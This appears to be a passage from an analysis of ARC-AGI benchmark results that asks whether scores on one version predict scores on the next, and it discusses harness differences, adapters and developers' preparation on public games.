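One pair of models can't establish a correlation, and data from many models would be hard to interpret. Newer models tend to do better on everything because companies improve their data, training and software at the same time, so a strong correlation between ARC-AGI scores and performance on practical work might mean only that both rise over time. A more informative study would compare models released in the same month with similar results on other tests but different ARC-AGI scores. If the models with higher ARC-AGI scores also did better on unfamiliar practical work,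 the benchmark would be measuring something useful that the other tests don't.

### Does one version predict the next?

Vahdati and colleagues called transfer between versions the critical diagnostic for ARC-AGI. In early 2026 they found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from the first version to the second for every type of system. By November, GPT-6.2 scored less than three points lower on the second version than on the first. But both versions use the same kind of puzzle, so practice for one can easily help with the other.

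The step from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 tests generality better because the format changed. ARC Prize lists 19 models with scores on both.

| ARC-AGI-2 score | Number of models | Lowest ARC-AGI-3 score | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 8 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10.1% |
| 80–90% | 3 | 2.6% | 35.0% | 72.4% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 7.8% | 97.6% | 100% |

Models rank in a similar order on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 (1 would mean exactly the same order). No model below 80% on ARC-AGI-2 scored well on ARC-AGI-3. Above 80%, however, the ARC-AGI-2 score is a poor guide to the ARC-AGI-3 score. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%.

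The list doesn't show which harness produced each ARC-AGI-3 score. GPT-5.6's score came from the standard harness, while Sonnet's harness may have given it more help. According to a note on the launch scorecard, quoted by intenex, GPT-5.6 Sol would score an estimated 30% or so with the kind of harness Astra used, which would still leave it more than 40 points behind Sonnet.

Harness differences don't account for all of the variation in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Six of the eight models above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 have published ARC-AGI-3 scores in the standard harness. Their ARC-AGI-2 scores are within six points of one another, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores range from 7.8% to 81.2%.

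Among the eight models that scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 scores differed sharply by release date. The two from July scored 7.8% and 30.2%, while the six from September or later scored above 96%. At least four of those six used an adapter, and by September companies had also had more than five months to study the public games. We therefore can't tell from the later scores how much of the ability came from general improvement and how much from preparation.

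The scores at launch are better evidence of transfer, because companies had much less chance to prepare. Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, got 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. What it had learned for the static puzzles didn't carry over to playing unfamiliar games efficiently in the standard harness. ARC Prize could repeat this test by running GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on its next benchmark before their developers have seen the format. High scores then would be much better evidence of general ability than the same scores six months later.
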